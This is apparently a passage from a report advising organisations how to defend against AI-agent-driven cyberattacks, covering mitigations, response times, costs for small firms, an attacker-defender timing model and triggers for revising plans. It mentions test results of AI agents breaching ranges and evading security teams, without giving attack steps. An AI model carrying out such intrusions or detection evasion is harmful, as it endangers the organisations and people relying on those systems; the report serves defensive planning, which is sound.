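| Take systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them | The FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against old and overlooked services |
| Use passkeys and protect administrator accounts | The NCSC found that agents often exploited default or leaked passwords |
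| Keep tested backups and rehearse incident response | A forecast of AI-powered ransomware; the agent tests did not measure recovery |

A passkey replaces a password with a secret stored on the user's device, so there is no reusable password to guess or leak. The evidence for removing exposed services is especially strong because it comes from real incidents and applies to human attackers too. The case for backups is based on experience with ordinary ransomware and on an NCSC forecast that an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure is highly likely by 2028 (reported in The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*).

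The advice also covers the period before a company can replace an old system. If the system faces the internet and the company cannot scan, patch or monitor it, the company should assume it may already be compromised, remove any administrator passwords stored on it, and restrict which other machines it can reach.

### Setting a response time

Attack times show how long defenders have to act. A security team that works nine to five on weekdays leaves the network unattended for 64 hours over a weekend. That is enough time for a median run on Zero Energy, even by GPT-6 Astra, the slower model. A full attack from outside might take longer, but several agents working together might be faster.

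The team has to complete its response between the first visible sign of an attack and its end. Suppose an attack takes three hours and triggers its first alert after one. An analyst needs 30 minutes to notice the alert, an hour to get permission to isolate the machine and 15 minutes to do it. The analyst stops the attack after 2 hours and 45 minutes, 15 minutes before it would have finished.

If the next model works twice as fast, the attack takes 90 minutes and triggers the alert after 30. The same response would finish 45 minutes after the attack succeeded. If managers had agreed in advance when analysts may isolate a machine, so that the decision took five minutes, the team would stop the attack 80 minutes after it began. This change doesn't require better software, but the company must first work out which machines it can disconnect without shutting down something essential.

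### Cost and smaller organisations

Many organisations cannot do everything on the list. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, Michael Adjej of the security firm Illumio warns that old systems, slow patching and the continuing cost of AI will limit what public bodies and infrastructure operators can adopt. He was discussing the NCSC's plan for a national network of defensive agents, but the same constraints apply to a single company. Kevin Marriott of the training firm Immersive asks whether anyone will act on the findings of large automated scans or whether those findings will "disappear into the abyss".

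A partial answer is that the measures vary greatly in cost. Switching off an unused service may save money, while patching within hours can require staff on call and a quick way to undo a faulty update. Before paying for round-the-clock monitoring, the company in the worked example could halve its risk by removing services. Marriott's question is harder to answer, because AISI needed its most experienced engineers to sort the reports from a two-week exercise. A company without such engineers should begin with a few critical systems and stop searching when it has more confirmed flaws than it can fix.

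Smaller organisations have fewer experts and may face a larger increase in attacks. In ransomware models by Murray and colleagues, AI led to more new attackers targeting small businesses than large ones, though these results are tentative. In 2025, the NCSC predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that become more vulnerable.

A small firm can still use passkeys, automatic updates and an outside monitoring service without running its own agents. It can also benefit from national services. ITPro reports that the NCSC's Early Warning service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises in the year to August 2026. The proposed Cyber Shield would scan for exposed systems across the country and block known malicious addresses, but the NCSC concedes that the project faces significant delivery challenges. These measures don't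 help a firm that ignores warnings or has nobody to respond to them.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* outlines joint work with the NCSC on using them to strengthen systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. Unlike most attackers, defenders can read their own source code, test without having to avoid detection, and permanently remove the flaws they find.

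Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until somebody fixes it. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders will. Attackers can also tolerate mistakes that defenders cannot. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security firm Forescout warns that a wrong automated action in a hospital or factory can be as disruptive as an attack.

In a simple model of how much timing matters, an attacker and a defender use equally good agents to search for the same flaw. Each has a constant daily chance of finding it and would take 60 days on average. The attacker wins by finding the flaw before the defender has fixed it.

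| Defender's head start | Attacker wins if the fix takes 30 days | Attacker wins if the fix takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 51% |
| 120 days | 11% | 7% |

With equal tools and no head start, the attacker has the advantage, because the defender needs extra time to fix the flaw. A four-month head start, the shorter end of AISI's lag, reverses this even when repairs are slow. Only defenders who can use the strongest models early get this head start, and OpenAI restricts Astra's advanced cyber functions to approved users. A real network also has many flaws. If 100 remained and the attacker won the race for only 7% of them, the attacker would still have about seven ways in.

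Michael Jepson of the security firm CybaVerse makes a different objection in Computer Weekly. He says organisations usually fall to weak passwords, poor monitoring and misconfiguration, and that much of this is a failure of process that an agent would not flag. AISI's exercise shows agents can find at least some serious misconfigurations. But an agent cannot make a company enforce its password policy, so better tools will help well-run organisations more than badly run ones.

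A RUSI commentary predicts that if attackers and defenders eventually have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will move to areas where people can still add something, such as insider threats, niche skills and attacks on physical equipment. Defenders who have fixed most of their software should also review who has access to sensitive systems and what a dishonest employee could do. Defenders who get early access to these tools and fix flaws quickly could gain more than attackers, but the many organisations that do neither will probably become more vulnerable.

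### When to revise the plan

Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A fixed review date is useful but not enough, because a single model release can make a plan obsolete. Organisations should also decide in advance which events will trigger a review and what to check first.

| Event | What to review |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model completes a range that only closed models had completed | The lead time; any temporary measures still in place |
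| An agent solves a hardened range from outside the network | The chance of a first foothold |
| Evasion scores rise clearly, or an agent defeats a capable security team in a test | The chance of stopping an attack; reliance on alerts |
| A measured attack time falls below the team's rehearsed response time | Who may isolate systems, and how quickly |
| The price of a successful attack falls sharply | The expected number of attempts |
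| A new model finds a serious path in the company's own systems | The Good-Turing estimate; all tests that used older models |
| The company adds a supplier, a cloud service or a new internet-facing system | The list of exposed systems; the attack chain |

The next version of Zero Energy, in which the attacker starts from outside, could trigger a review of the estimated chance of a first foothold. If nothing on the list happens, the company should still review the plan at least every six months. At AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that the best models can complete grows about 2.4-fold in six months.
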